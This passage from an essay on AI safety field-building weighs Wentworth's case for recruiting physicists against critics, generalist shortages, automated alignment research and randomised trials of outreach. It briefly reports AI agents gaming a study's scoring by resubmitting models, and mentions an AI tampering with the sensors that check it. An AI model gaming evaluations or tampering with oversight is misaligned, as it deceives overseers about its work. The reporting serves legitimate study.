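Wentworth thinks newcomers also drift towards easy problems on their own, so selection is only part of the explanation. His third character, Carol, studies the same problem as Alice and realises that an AI might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. People then couldn't detect failures or train the AI to avoid them. She wonders whether anyone could manage without accurate sensors, sees nowhere to start, and within seconds goes back to something easier. Afterwards she justifies the choice, perhaps by saying that her work will help with near-term AI systems, which can then solve the rest. Wentworth thinks that most often she never asks whether her work helps, because the people around her treat it as useful.

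His evidence is mostly his own impression of researchers. He also mentions a workshop where people had to plan complete solutions to levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* before trying them. Participants reliably added a simplifying assumption and declared the level impossible without it. One commenter doubted that researchers behave like Carol, since in his experience the community rewards anyone who describes a new difficulty. Another replied that researchers certainly do behave this way, and that five years earlier they were more honest about it and said openly that the real problems were too hard and that they needed to eat.

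That reply suggests a different cause, which is money. Another reader recalled spending months at a time on the hard version of the problem, isolated and unfunded, and burning out each time. If there are many such people, funders could get more work on hard problems by supporting those already trying, without recruiting physicists. One commenter proposed paying some newcomers for a year or two, without the usual six-month grant deadlines. But funders would still have to tell promising researchers with no visible results from unpromising ones. They look for visible results partly because they have no better way to do this.

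### Why physicists

Someone who can make progress on a hard problem has no reason to turn away from it or leave the field. Wentworth says such people exist, and that physicists tend to see how to start on the problem as soon as they understand it. He was thinking of the people at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory. He puts the necessary skill at roughly the level of a "physics postdoc", a researcher who has recently finished a doctorate. He cares more about the skill than the credential, and has only an undergraduate degree himself. But he doubts that a doctorate in most other technical subjects, including machine learning, now gives people the same general ability.

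In the comments he explained that he valued physicists for their knowledge of applied mathematics as well as their intelligence. A person with broad technical knowledge can notice that an alignment problem resembles a familiar one and borrow the tools that worked on it.

An organiser of ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, had tried something similar and was disappointed. The organiser recruited mainly for raw intelligence, approaching International Mathematical Olympiad medallists and students at the École normale supérieure in Paris, and ran a symposium on whether an AI would let people correct it. The people who succeeded in the long run were motivated, had read Yudkowsky's essays, came from effective altruism, reasoned carefully and shared their work online, but they were not the top students. ML4Good now scores applicants on several indicators, because the organiser sees little correlation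 between very high intelligence and good long-term work.

The organiser gave no figures. Everyone in those groups was exceptionally able, so small differences in ability were unlikely to explain who did well, much as height doesn't explain who is the best player on a professional basketball team. The experience is therefore good evidence that ability isn't enough, but weak evidence that a field can do without it. The recruits were also younger than postdocs, and another commenter, who seems to have known the work, added that the organisers had never tried to recruit doctoral students.

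The organiser's other example was Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who spent time on AI safety at OpenAI and, in the organiser's opinion, mostly applied techniques he already knew. Wentworth considers borrowed tools an advantage. But people with good tools may pick problems that suit those tools, and eminent researchers can do this as easily as students.

Other commenters thought Wentworth had named the wrong qualities. One argued that the hard parts of alignment need people who can form new concepts and remain confused for years. Darwin and Einstein both went years without publishable results on their main questions. This commenter advised against gathering physics postdocs and hoping for progress, and thought Yudkowsky's essays had been one of the better recruiting methods because unusual people selected themselves by reading them. The commenter shared Wentworth's view that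 the problems are hard, but this argument supports broad outreach. A sceptic replied that we remember the obsessive scientists who turned out to be right and forget the rest. The reviewer who gave Wentworth's essay +4 also thought that people with well-developed curiosity and research taste can do great alignment work without trying to solve alignment directly.

Physicists may also not be interested. The ML4Good organiser predicted that few would be, and that those few would not do good work. Two physicists did volunteer in the comments. One was a doctoral student who expected AI to kill everyone and was willing to be the underpaid assistant of someone with grand theoretical plans. The student knew of no way into the field except applying to MATS. The other had a doctorate in string field theory from Cambridge and asked for funding. Both already read LessWrong, and the student had followed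 it for years, so they are not typical of physicists. They already wanted to do the work but lacked positions, so a recruiter would have had little persuading to do.

### Students, training and a separate community

Wentworth blames university effective altruism groups for the supply of ordinary recruits. He believes they have been the main way into alignment and attract fairly standard science students from fairly standard universities. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, replied that this was wrong for his programme, where only about a fifth of recent participants were undergraduates. Wentworth could still be right about where people first heard of AI risk, because someone may join MATS years after learning about it in a student group.

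A field could also train people to the level it needs. Wentworth tried this to some extent and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study, although he later said that self-study could supply most of it for people who stay motivated. Kidd agrees that producing a researcher takes a long time and that many people drop out. But he thinks newcomers often need an apprenticeship, because mentors pass on knowledge that nobody has written down. Mentors are scarce, so MATS concentrates on speeding up people already heading into the field. If either man is right, a field that needs researchers soon should look for people who have finished most of their training. This favours experienced professionals over undergraduates, whether or not the professionals are physicists.

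Finally, Wentworth proposes that the physicists form a mostly separate community so that they don't pick up the field's existing habits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is a partial precedent. One commenter, whom the institute had once supported, said it had made solid contributions but thought it had become something of an echo chamber and paid too little attention to earlier research. An organiser of ILIAD disliked seeing the conference pulled into a "culture war" and warned that contempt for mainstream research was hardening in parts of the community.

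Separation could also make recruitment harder. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that outsiders view the field with suspicion, much as they would someone recruiting for a religion. A small, isolated group of theorists is unlikely to reassure academic physicists. Another commenter argued more modestly that mainstream safety research now has plenty of people, so an additional theorist probably adds more than an additional experimenter. Funders could support more theorists without founding a separate community.

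### The case for organisers, managers and communicators

Wentworth and most of his critics assume that the field mainly needs better researchers. Clay (2025) disputes this in *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers*, citing a survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism, who considered leadership, policy expertise and media engagement more neglected than research talent. He argues that young people become researchers because that is what most programmes offer, which leaves fewer people for other work. The survey is small, and Clay himself wanted an independent study of where the field's talent goes.

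Topaz and colleagues (2026), in *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers. It's generalists*, make a similar case for programme managers, operations staff and leaders of organisations. They argue that a capable young person can see how to become a researcher, because fellowships provide a route and a credential. Nothing comparable exists for someone who would be good at running an organisation, so that person applies for a technical fellowship too. Topaz and colleagues think the shortage limits how much the field can do with its growing funds. Kairos and Constellation announced a residency for generalists alongside this argument, so the argument also served to promote the residency.

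Evidence from hiring partly supports their view. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Needs Generalists* reports that research vacancies attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies often attract only a few. But a commenter who was taking a bootcamp for people entering the field described several talented generalists there who wanted AI safety jobs and couldn't get them. Both accounts can be true if employers want experience that these applicants don't have. Another investigation of the same shortage, which its writers say was independent, found demand for senior operations staff who know how things work outside the field. If those are the people employers mainly lack, a course for beginners will take years to produce them.

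Experienced managers are far more common in the general population than people who can do what Wentworth wants, so a popular podcast could reach many of them. They are also harder to list in advance than mathematicians because they leave less public evidence of their ability. Someone who fully accepts Wentworth's essay could therefore still favour broad outreach for management jobs. A recruiter could also approach people who already run laboratories, charities or government teams, though holding such a job is weaker evidence of ability than having proved a theorem.

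### What AI agents can already do

Since Wentworth wrote, AI agents have begun to do some alignment research themselves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to correct in small open models, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour on a single processor and shared their results. Each agent aimed to raise the model's scores on three to five public tests. A separate test, which the agents never saw, confirmed the improvement for all ten faults.

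Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on one of the faults. These people had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on each of the seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues paid people $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour to run. They also started 30 new agent runs from a human idea, and these did no better than 30 runs without one.

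Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The people submitted an idea and never saw how it did, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Researchers at leading AI companies might also have produced stronger ideas. The result still matters to field-builders, because the agents add the ability to make 150 attempts cheaply. They can now do much of the work that a new researcher might do on a well-defined fault with a good test.

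Chen and colleagues chose such faults because success is measurable. They contrast these faults with eliciting latent knowledge, which is Alice's problem, and with scalable oversight, the area that includes Bob's, which is the supervision of AI on tasks that people struggle to judge. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn that if agents do that kind of work, their research may look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. Developers would then be confident that a dangerous system was safe.

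The agents are prone to streetlighting too. When Chen and colleagues asked them to reduce flattery, 98% of their methods were variations on one approach already prominent in the literature. A filter that accepted only unusual proposals produced more novel methods, one of which generalised much better than the usual approach and another worse. Agents also broke the rules in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance. People have to notice this behaviour, choose which faults the agents should try to fix, and build good tests for those faults.

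### Whether agents can choose what to work on

Choosing a research project is harder to automate than carrying one out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models prefer the same safety research proposals as experienced researchers. Ten researchers, with between six months and four years in AI safety, scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers clearly preferred one. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Almost all the others were close to the 50% expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

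Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how neatly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Developers may be able to fix faults like these fairly quickly, so a recruiter shouldn't assume that the gap will last a whole career.

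The human scores are at least as relevant to recruitment. Before the discussions, researchers who had judged the same proposals agreed on which was better only 53% of the time. The 77% applies to pairs that Baig and colleagues selected because one researcher felt confident and saw a large difference. The researchers had 90 minutes to judge 15 proposals, or six minutes each. A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. With more time, the researchers might well have agreed more. But people who select applicants or award grants often work quickly too, and their choices among research plans may not be much more consistent.

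*IdeaTaste* (2026) describes a larger test in four areas of computer science. It compared more than 90,000 proposals from AI agents, which were given the literature up to 2025, with what researchers in each area published in 2026. The agents were fairly good at finding the topics that researchers went on to study, but worse at turning a topic into the concrete approaches those researchers took.

Both tests use the judgement of existing researchers as the standard. If Wentworth is right that most of the field prefers easy problems, a model could score perfectly on *TASTE* by choosing easy problems too. The ten judges were all experimental researchers, and nobody has reported how physicists would score the same proposals. So the tests show that current models don't reliably make the choices that today's safety researchers make, but not whether Wentworth's recruits would choose better problems.

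The work that still needs people therefore includes choosing problems, designing tests and finding errors in plausible results, as well as the management that Clay and Topaz want. Technical knowledge helps with much of this, but the applied mathematics that Wentworth prized in physicists is probably less scarce than when he wrote, since anyone can now ask a model for it. Judgement is harder to spot in advance than technical knowledge because it leaves fewer public signs. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* describes one attempt to test for it, in which about 394 applicants in 2026 assessed a hypothetical research direction during selection. MATS marked some of them as cheats for misusing AI tools.

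## Controlled experiments on outreach and recruitment

The Center for AI Safety's modellers had to guess how much a party changed its guests' later research. A randomised trial would have compared the guests with similar people who stayed at home. Researchers in such a trial randomly choose who gets a visit, a letter or a place on a course, so the groups differ only by chance beforehand, and any large difference afterwards was probably caused by the outreach. Economists have run trials like this on students and job applicants, following them to different steps of the funnel, but nearly all the trials end before any participant does research.

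### One-hour visits and short emails

In the 2015–16 school year, 56 women scientists visited high schools around Paris and spent an hour with each class. Breda, Grenet and colleagues (2023), in *How Effective are Female Role Models in Steering Girls towards STEM?*, measured the effects of the visits. The L'Oréal Foundation ran the programme and helped pay for the study. Each visitor showed slides and two three-minute videos about stereotypes in science, then talked about her own career and answered questions. Head teachers at 98 schools chose which classes could take part, and the researchers randomly chose half of those classes for a visit. The classes had 19,451 students, about 15 years old in grade 10 and about 17 in the final year of the science track.

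The visits had no detectable effect on the younger students' choice of track for the following year. Among girls in the final year, the share who went on to selective science programmes, which lead to France's most prestigious graduate schools, rose from 11.0% to 14.1%. The share entering maths, physics, computing or engineering rose from 16.6% to 20.0%. That is about one extra girl for every two classes after a one-hour visit. But the share studying any science rose by only two percentage points, which could be chance, so the visits partly moved girls from one science to another. The visits had no detectable effect on boys' choices, but the trial was too small to show that girls responded more than boys.

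The whole effect on selective programmes came from girls who scored in the top half on the final maths exam. Their enrolment rose by 6.5 percentage points from 19%, while girls in the bottom half didn't respond. This is encouraging for broad outreach, because everyone in the room heard the same talk and the best-prepared girls acted on it. However, all these girls had chosen the science track two years before and were a few months from choosing a degree, so the visits seem to have worked on people who had only one decision left to make.

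The effect also depended on who gave the talk. Thirty-five of the visitors worked for L'Oréal and 21 were doctoral students or recent PhDs. The employees raised girls' enrolment in selective programmes by 5.4 points, while the students and recent PhDs had no discernible effect. The two groups were equally good at correcting the belief that men are better at maths, but the employees did much more to make a scientific job look attractive. They were older on average, had permanent posts and probably earned more. Visitors picked their own schools, so this comparison is weaker than the main one, but the gap remained after Breda and colleagues allowed for differences between the schools, students and visitors. Extra slides on pay and employment, which 36 of the visitors received, made no clear difference. An AI safety group that sends its doctoral students to speak to undergraduates might do better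 to send someone with a settled job in the field.

The talks also told students that few women work in science and, as a side effect, the share of final-year girls who agreed that "women do not really like science" rose from 7% to 12%. Girls who became more convinced that women face discrimination were, if anything, less likely to choose a selective programme. Recruiters who dwell on how small or embattled their field is could run a similar risk.

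Emails are cheaper than visits, but the evidence for them is weaker. Bayer, Bhanot and Lozano (2019), in *Does Simple Information Provision Lead to More Diverse Classrooms?*, studied 2,710 women and minority students about to enter nine American liberal arts colleges. One group heard nothing from the economics department, a second got two friendly emails over the summer suggesting an economics course, and a third got the same emails with examples of economists and their research. Of the students who got no emails, 15.2% completed an economics course in their first semester. The plain emails raised this by 1.5 percentage points and the fuller ones by 3.0.

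The first of these differences could easily be due to chance. The second has a p-value of 0.09, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eleven. Over the full academic year, the second gap shrank to 1.2 points on a base of 28.4%, well within the range of chance. Some students may have taken in autumn a course they would otherwise have taken in spring. Bayer and colleagues mention this possibility but still conclude that more information would lead more such students to study economics, which their full-year figures don't yet support. In Cotton-Barratt's terms, the emails may have advanced some recruitment without adding to it.

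*A Simple Nudge Increases Socioeconomic Diversity in Undergraduate Economics* reports a later trial with more than 2,200 students already taking introductory economics. Among minority students and students whose parents had no degree, messages about the economics major raised the share who chose it by five percentage points. The effect was larger among students with better results. Choosing a major is a bigger commitment than taking one course, but these students, like the French girls, were already close to making that choice.

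### A six-dollar mailing and its sequel

Many American students with excellent test scores and little money never apply to a selective college, even though financial aid would often make it cheaper than the college they attend. They are scattered across the country, often with few or no equally strong classmates, so admissions staff can't afford to visit them. Advocates of broad outreach suspect that people suited to AI safety are similarly scattered.

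In *Expanding College Opportunities for High-Achieving, Low Income Students*, Hoxby and Turner (2013) could write to such students individually because the organisations that run the college admissions tests shared their data. They combined test scores with hundreds of facts about each student's school and neighbourhood to estimate family income. Then they randomly chose 3,000 final-year students to receive a packet and another 3,000 to receive nothing. They report mainly on the two thirds who fitted their target group. The packet, which cost about $6 per student, explained how to apply, showed what different colleges would really cost, and contained application-fee waivers that needed no paperwork.

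Students who were sent the packet submitted 19% more applications. They were 31% more likely to be admitted to a college where most students had scores like theirs, and 19% more likely to enrol in one. Students from richer families, or from schools with many high achievers, responded less, so the mailing worked best on able students whom ordinary recruiting missed. It was still targeted recruitment, and it relied on a national test to identify those students. AI safety has no such test, so field-builders who want to reach scattered talent have to let people identify themselves.

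Hoxby and Turner also published larger figures, such as 48% more applications and a 46% higher chance of enrolling in a matching college. They calculated these by dividing the measured effects by 0.4, because only 40% of students sent fee waivers in an earlier year remembered the mailing when surveyed by telephone. This is right only if the packet had no effect on anyone who forgot it. They thought the larger figures were the better guide to what a well-known organisation, such as the College Board (which runs the SAT), could achieve, because families would be less likely to throw its letters away.

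The College Board took up the idea and, according to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, planned to contact 20,000 students in one summer at $8 each. The vice-president in charge said of the students that "once you put the information in front of them, they will act". The College Board's researchers later tested a much larger campaign. *A national-level informational experiment to promote enrollment in selective colleges* (Gurantz, Howell and colleagues, 2020) followed about 785,000 low- and middle-income students in the top half of test-takers, who were due to finish school in 2016 and 2017. Most received emails. Others received brochures with a personal list of twelve colleges, and some of these students also got fee waivers, free score reports or offers of advice.

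The campaign did not change where students enrolled. Without it, 64.5% went to a four-year college. The estimated effect on that share was zero, and the trial was large enough to rule out an increase of more than 0.4 percentage points. Students also did not move to more selective colleges in any meaningful number, although about a third of them looked at the web pages the College Board had prepared for them. One group that was offered extra free score reports sent 9% more, but to both more and less selective colleges, and its enrolment stayed the same. An organiser who counted only page views or applications would have wrongly concluded that the campaign worked.

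The second trial does not clearly refute the first. In the subgroup most like Hoxby and Turner's, the campaign raised the typical SAT score at the college attended by 2.7 points (standard error 2.7), while the original mailing had raised it by 15.5 points (standard error 7.1). The difference is 12.8 points, with a standard error of about 7.6, so chance could account for it. The original effect may also have been real but smaller than it looked, or the College Board may have run a worse campaign. Hoxby took the second view, telling Chalkbeat (2019), an education news site, that the initiative did not replicate her experiment.

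Gurantz and colleagues suggest several reasons why their results might have differed from Hoxby and Turner's. The College Board didn't want to recommend particular colleges. Students may have read its letters differently because they mostly dealt with it as a company that charged them for tests. And by 2016 many colleges and charities, some of them inspired by the earlier research, were already contacting the same students. If that last reason is right, a message has less effect as more people send it, which matters for AI safety now that the subject is in the news every day. But in the most similar subgroup, 67% went to a four-year college, compared with roughly 72% of Hoxby and Turner's students, so the original problem largely remained.

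The sequel also changes how mailings compare with personal advice. Hoxby and Turner calculated that every $10 spent on their packet led to four more college applications, while $10 spent on expert counselling, at $600 per student, led to 0.006. But the counselling trial was too small to give a reliable figure, and if a mailing has no effect, it is poor value however little it costs. Gurantz and colleagues reviewed other trials and report that one-to-one counselling consistently improved applications and attendance, while large campaigns that mostly provided information had almost no effect.

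### What a selective programme adds

Measuring what a selective programme adds requires a comparison with equally promising people who didn't get in. *STEM Summer Programs for Underrepresented Youth Increase STEM Degrees* (Cohodes, Ho and Robles, 2022) makes this comparison for three programmes run by an unnamed elite technical university in the north-eastern United States. The programmes were for high-school students, mainly from groups underrepresented in science. From 2014 to 2016, the university allocated places partly by lottery among strong applicants, and the researchers followed both winners and losers through college. The trial covered 2,084 students, according to *The Effects of STEM Summer Programs on College Major, Persistence, and Graduation*, a summary by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials.

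One programme lasted six weeks and offered a short version of the university's first-year curriculum. Another lasted one week. The third ran for six months, mostly online, with a five-day visit to the campus. All three also taught students about college admissions. Among applicants who weren't offered a place, 52% earned a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics within six years.

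| Programme offered | Earned a science degree within six years | Gain over the 52% without an offer | Share of the successes due to the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks on campus | 64% | 12 points | 19% |
| One week on campus | 64% | 12 points | 19% |
| Six months, mostly online | 55% | 3 points (could be chance) | 5% |

Nearly two thirds of the students the university invited for six weeks went on to earn science degrees, but about four fifths of those would have done so anyway, so counting graduates alone would greatly overstate the programme's effect. The remaining fifth is still a large effect for one summer, and a remarkable one for a single week. Many students who lost the lottery went to other summer programmes, so the effect is what the university's programme added beyond whatever else the students would have done. The same comparison is appropriate for estimating what one AI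 safety fellowship adds, because people who are turned down by one often apply to another.

80,000 Hours assumed that BlueDot's course deserved credit for about a tenth of its alumni's careers, which is between the figures for the online and residential programmes. This suggests that it would be a mistake to credit a short course with most of its alumni's careers. It doesn't confirm the assumption of a tenth, because science degrees are much more common than jobs in AI safety.

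Cohodes and colleagues also examined why the programmes worked. Participants' study skills improved only a little. Mainly, they learned how college admissions work and applied more ambitiously, and the share who earned a degree from an elite college rose by 9 to 15 percentage points. Graduation rates rose about as much as one would expect from the better colleges they attended. In the six-week programme, most of the extra elite degrees came from the host university, and some evidence suggested that its admissions staff treated attendance as a mark of quality.

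Part of the benefit therefore came from students taking places that would otherwise have gone to someone else. An elite university admits a limited number of people each year, and a trial that follows only its own applicants can't count those who lost out. Similarly, if an AI safety fellowship mainly helps its fellows win scarce research jobs, a trial would show a large effect on their careers even though the field gained few extra researchers. The field might still gain better researchers if the fellowship helps employers choose whom to hire.

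### The advertisement and the cost of applying

Recruiters can also change who applies by describing the work differently. Ashraf, Bandiera, Davenport and Lee (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, tested this when the Zambian government was recruiting for a new kind of community health worker. The advertisements stressed career prospects in some districts and service to the community in others. The career message drew in some applicants who cared less about helping others. But the talented applicants it drew in cared about helping others as much as anyone, and they were the ones who got the jobs. They did more work than the people recruited with the community message, and health improved more in the areas they served, including a fall in child malnutrition.

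This trial followed people further than any of the others, from application and selection through to their work and its results. It is relevant to the common worry in AI safety that good salaries and prestige will attract people who don't care about the problem. In Zambia, the wider appeal did attract some people like this, but the selection process screened them out. Screening may be harder in AI safety, because useful research is harder to observe than household visits, and a famous fellowship is more exposed to adversarial selection.

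The effort of applying also affects who applies. *The Selection of Talent* (Abebe, Caria and Ortiz-Ospina, 2021) reports an experiment in which an employer in Ethiopia offered some job-seekers a small payment to apply. The payment attracted more able applicants. The researchers concluded that applying was expensive for these job-seekers and that the cost tended to be higher for the more able ones. Local recruiters underestimated how much the payment would help. The trial measured the quality of applicants, which is an early step in the funnel.

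A demanding application may keep out people who aren't serious, as organisers often assume, and still put off some of the best candidates. A long work test is harder to fit in for a busy engineer than for a student with a free summer, so an AI safety programme that wants experienced people could pay them for their time. Payment could also attract many unsuited applicants, and in the earlier worked example an influx of such applicants sharply lowered the share of entrants who were suited.

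Hoxby and Turner's trial, which also tested parts of the packet separately, shows another limit. Fee waivers alone increased applications nearly as much as the full packet did, but had less effect on where students enrolled. Advice on choosing and applying to colleges affected applications less than the waivers did, and enrolment more. Most of the students could already have had their fees waived by filling in a form, so a little paperwork had been enough to deter them. Removing it increased applications, but students also needed the advice to apply to suitable colleges.

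### Applying the results to AI safety

All these people were choosing among well-known options. A student in the last year of school has to choose something by a deadline, and the degree courses already exist. A forty-year-old engineer who hears about AI safety can do nothing and keep a good job. Entering the field may mean taking a pay cut and learning a new subject, and there might not be a post at the end. One talk or letter is therefore unlikely to achieve as much with the engineer as it did in a French classroom. But the engineer may never have heard of the work, whereas American students all know that colleges exist, so new information could change more minds, at least at the first step.

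The trials are more useful as a warning that page views, applications and even enrolment in a first course can all rise without changing what people end up doing. This makes it risky to judge an AI safety campaign by its sign-ups, but careers are much harder to study. Suppose that one in 10,000 viewers of a popular video would enter the field anyway, and that the video doubles this rate. That would be an enormous success, but a trial would need about 235,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, and would have to follow them for years.

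Selective programmes are easier to test. If 10% of borderline applicants would end up working in AI safety without a fellowship and 15% with one, about 700 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference. No single programme is likely to have that many borderline applicants in a year, but several together might. The programmes would admit their clearest choices as usual and draw lots among the next few hundred applicants. Organisers would have to turn down some people they slightly preferred, but this would matter little if their rankings near the cut-off are as unreliable as the research judgements in *TASTE* were. The result would apply only to borderline applicants, though. If a few exceptional people account for most of a programme's value, the lottery would leave them out, because every programme would admit them outright.

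## National campaigns and long-term career records

Two recent British campaigns tried to change what large numbers of people studied or did for a living. Neither had a control group, so the evidence about them is weaker than evidence from a trial. But they operated at the scale that supporters of broad outreach want, and one has detailed records of its spending. Records of individual careers also lack a control group, but they partly make up for it by following people for decades, long enough to include patents and papers, which most of the trials did not track.

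### A campaign that missed its target

Pupils in England usually choose three or four subjects at 16 and take A-level exams in them two years later. Your Life, a campaign led by businesses and backed by the government, began in May 2014 and aimed to raise the number of A-level students in maths and physics by 50% in three years. According to the Centre for Public Impact's *The UK's Your Life campaign* (2018), the organisers made 140 YouTube videos, ran an invention competition, took pupils to see employers such as Shazam and Amazon, and built an app to match them with companies. They said they had reached 23% of the UK's 16-year-olds with at least one of these activities. The government contributed just over £1 million, and businesses added money and staff.

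| A-level entries | 2014 | 2017 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 83,200 | 88,830 | +6.8% |
| Physics | 33,590 | 33,840 | +0.7% |
| Chemistry | 49,130 | 48,760 | −0.8% |
| Biology | 58,090 | 56,950 | −2.0% |

Meeting the target would have taken about 124,800 entries in maths and 50,400 in physics, so the campaign missed it by a long way. But we can't tell from these totals what the campaign achieved. Without Your Life, physics might have shrunk as biology did, in which case the campaign did some good, or it might have grown by the same 250 students anyway.

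Biology and chemistry are an imperfect substitute for the missing comparison group, since the campaign concentrated on physics and maths. Together they lost 1.4% of their entries, so physics did about two percentage points better and maths about eight. But maths had other help, including a separate national programme for further mathematics. The government spent £990 million on science and maths schemes between 2007 and 2017, nearly a thousand times what it gave Your Life, and some of that money surely affected the same pupils.

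The timing is also a problem. Students who sat their exams in 2017 had mostly chosen their subjects in 2015, about a year into the campaign. Students it reached in its last year would not appear in the figures until 2018 or 2019.

Even a successful campaign would have been hard to detect in national totals. If Your Life had raised physics take-up by a tenth among the 23% of pupils it reached, an excellent result for a few videos and a school trip, physics entries would have risen by 2.3%, or about 770 students. Biology lost more students than that over the same three years. The organisers could have calculated before announcing the target that meeting it through those 23% alone would require more than tripling their take-up of physics.

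After a single visit to an employer, 77% of pupils said they would consider studying maths and physics, which is encouraging but hard to interpret without knowing how many would have said so before the visit. The Centre for Public Impact notes that the organisers set up no way to measure the campaign's effects. They could have measured them cheaply by inviting more schools than they had room for, allocating the trips by lottery, and comparing A-level choices at the schools that won and lost the draw two years later.

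### What it costs to recruit a teacher

The Department for Education's advertising for new teachers had a much better evaluation. The campaign, Your Future | Their Future, used television, social media, search advertisements and other channels to send people to a website where they could register an interest in teaching, and some later applied to train. Lane, Peycheva and colleagues (2019), in *Your Future*, evaluated the campaign up to January 2016. Battiston, Conlon and colleagues (2019), in *Your Future*, extended the analysis to March 2018. Both teams worked for London Economics, a consultancy the department hired.

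Since advertisements ran nationally, the economists had no group of graduates who hadn't seen them. They compared weeks instead. For each week they recorded how much advertising ran, along with the time of year, holidays, pay and graduate unemployment. They then fitted an equation that predicted website visits from all of these:

visits in a week = effect of season, pay and jobs + effect of advertising + error

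Setting the advertising to zero gives a baseline, the number of visits they would expect without the campaign. The difference between the baseline and the full prediction is their estimate of the advertising's effect. They did the same for registrations. The method works only if the equation includes everything else that makes people think about teaching. This is hard to achieve because the department advertises most heavily from January to April, when interest is high anyway.

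The table below shows the results for the academic year 2016/17, when the department spent about £10 million. Each cost is the whole budget divided by the number in that row, which for the last two costs is an estimated number of applicants.

| Step | Number due to advertising | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Visit to the website | 2,240,000 | £4.48 |
| Registration for a secondary subject | 49,700 | £202 |
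| Applicant for a secondary subject | 8,150 | about £1,230 |
| Applicant for a shortage subject | 2,980 | about £3,400 |

Shortage subjects here are maths, physics, chemistry, computing and modern languages. The conversion rate from visit to application was about 0.4%.

Nearly half of the 8,150 applicants applied the year after they registered. Some probably took longer, but the data didn't extend far enough to count them. People who judge an outreach campaign after a few months could therefore miss much of its effect. Changing career to AI safety may well take longer than applying for a teaching course.

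The figures for applicants are less certain than those for visits and registrations. When Battiston and colleagues modelled applications directly, they estimated that advertising caused about 80% of them, which they thought unlikely. They instead multiplied the number of registrations due to advertising by the share of registrants who usually go on to apply. This assumes that people who registered because of advertising are as likely to apply as those who would have registered anyway, and they accept that it probably overstates the effect. If people who registered because of advertising were only half as likely to apply, and the total number of applicants stayed the same, advertising would account for about 5,700 applicants at a cost of roughly £1,800 each. The method may also understate the effect, because only about 48% of applicants in 2017/18 had registered on the website in that year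 or the one before, and the campaign may have influenced some of the others.

Lane and colleagues had earlier tried to estimate how many people started training because of the advertising. They credited the first three and a half years, which cost about £12 million, with roughly 13,000 trainees, or about £920 per trainee. That estimate of 13,000 looks high. They had found about 62,000 extra registrations in those years, which would have produced some 10,000 applicants at the later conversion rate of about 16%, and not every applicant gets a place. The estimate of 13,000 is possible only if the advertising also brought in many trainees who never registered. Lane and colleagues warned that they could not check their assumption, and they declined to estimate how many trainees went on to qualify, so the campaign's cost per qualified teacher is unknown.

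### Television and narrower channels

The records also show that the cost gap between channels was wider when the people sought were rarer. In 2016/17, television and online video cost about twice as much per visit as social media, but 24 times as much per registration in a shortage subject.

| Cost in 2016/17 of an extra | Television and video | Social media | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit | £5.22 | £2.28 | 2.3 |
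| Registration, all secondary subjects | £563 | £51 | 11 |
| Registration, shortage subjects | £3,856 | £159 | 24 |

A social media company can limit an advertisement to people with a particular degree, while a television channel shows it to everyone watching. If the same pattern applies to AI safety, advertising to a mass audience might be a reasonable way to find campaigners or managers but an expensive way to find mathematicians.

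The comparison is probably unfair to television. Someone who sees a television advertisement may click on a social media post a week later, and under the equation, social media would get the credit. It is difficult to separate the effects of channels that run at the same time, and the two evaluations did it very differently. For 2013/14, Lane and colleagues credited newspaper and magazine advertising with 4,470 registrations and search advertising with none. For the same year, Battiston and colleagues credited 1,300 to the press and 7,100 to search. Their totals, about 10,000 and 13,000, were much closer. The earlier team also left out channels whose estimated effect was negative, which guards against absurd results but tends to raise the total. I would trust the overall effect to within perhaps a third, and the ranking of channels less.

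Returns also fell as spending grew. The department's budget rose from about £6 million in 2015/16 to £10 million in 2016/17, but the number of registrations due to advertising rose only from 45,100 to 49,700. Each additional registration therefore cost nearly £900, more than four times the average. Conditions changed between the two years, so some of the increase may have other causes. Still, a funder deciding whether to double the budget of an AI safety campaign should estimate the cost of each additional recruit rather than rely on the average, which includes the people who were easiest to persuade.

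Registrations in shortage subjects fell as graduate unemployment fell, while registrations across all secondary subjects showed no such pattern. A physics graduate with several job offers has less reason to look at a teaching website, and the same must be true of machine-learning engineers. Each registration that came through a search advertisement was associated with only about half an extra registration overall. The data on search were incomplete, but this suggests that many of these people were already looking for the website and would have found it without the advertisement. A programme that asks its applicants how they heard of it, and credits each channel with everyone who names it, will count people who would have applied anyway.

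### Girls' intentions and their A-level choices

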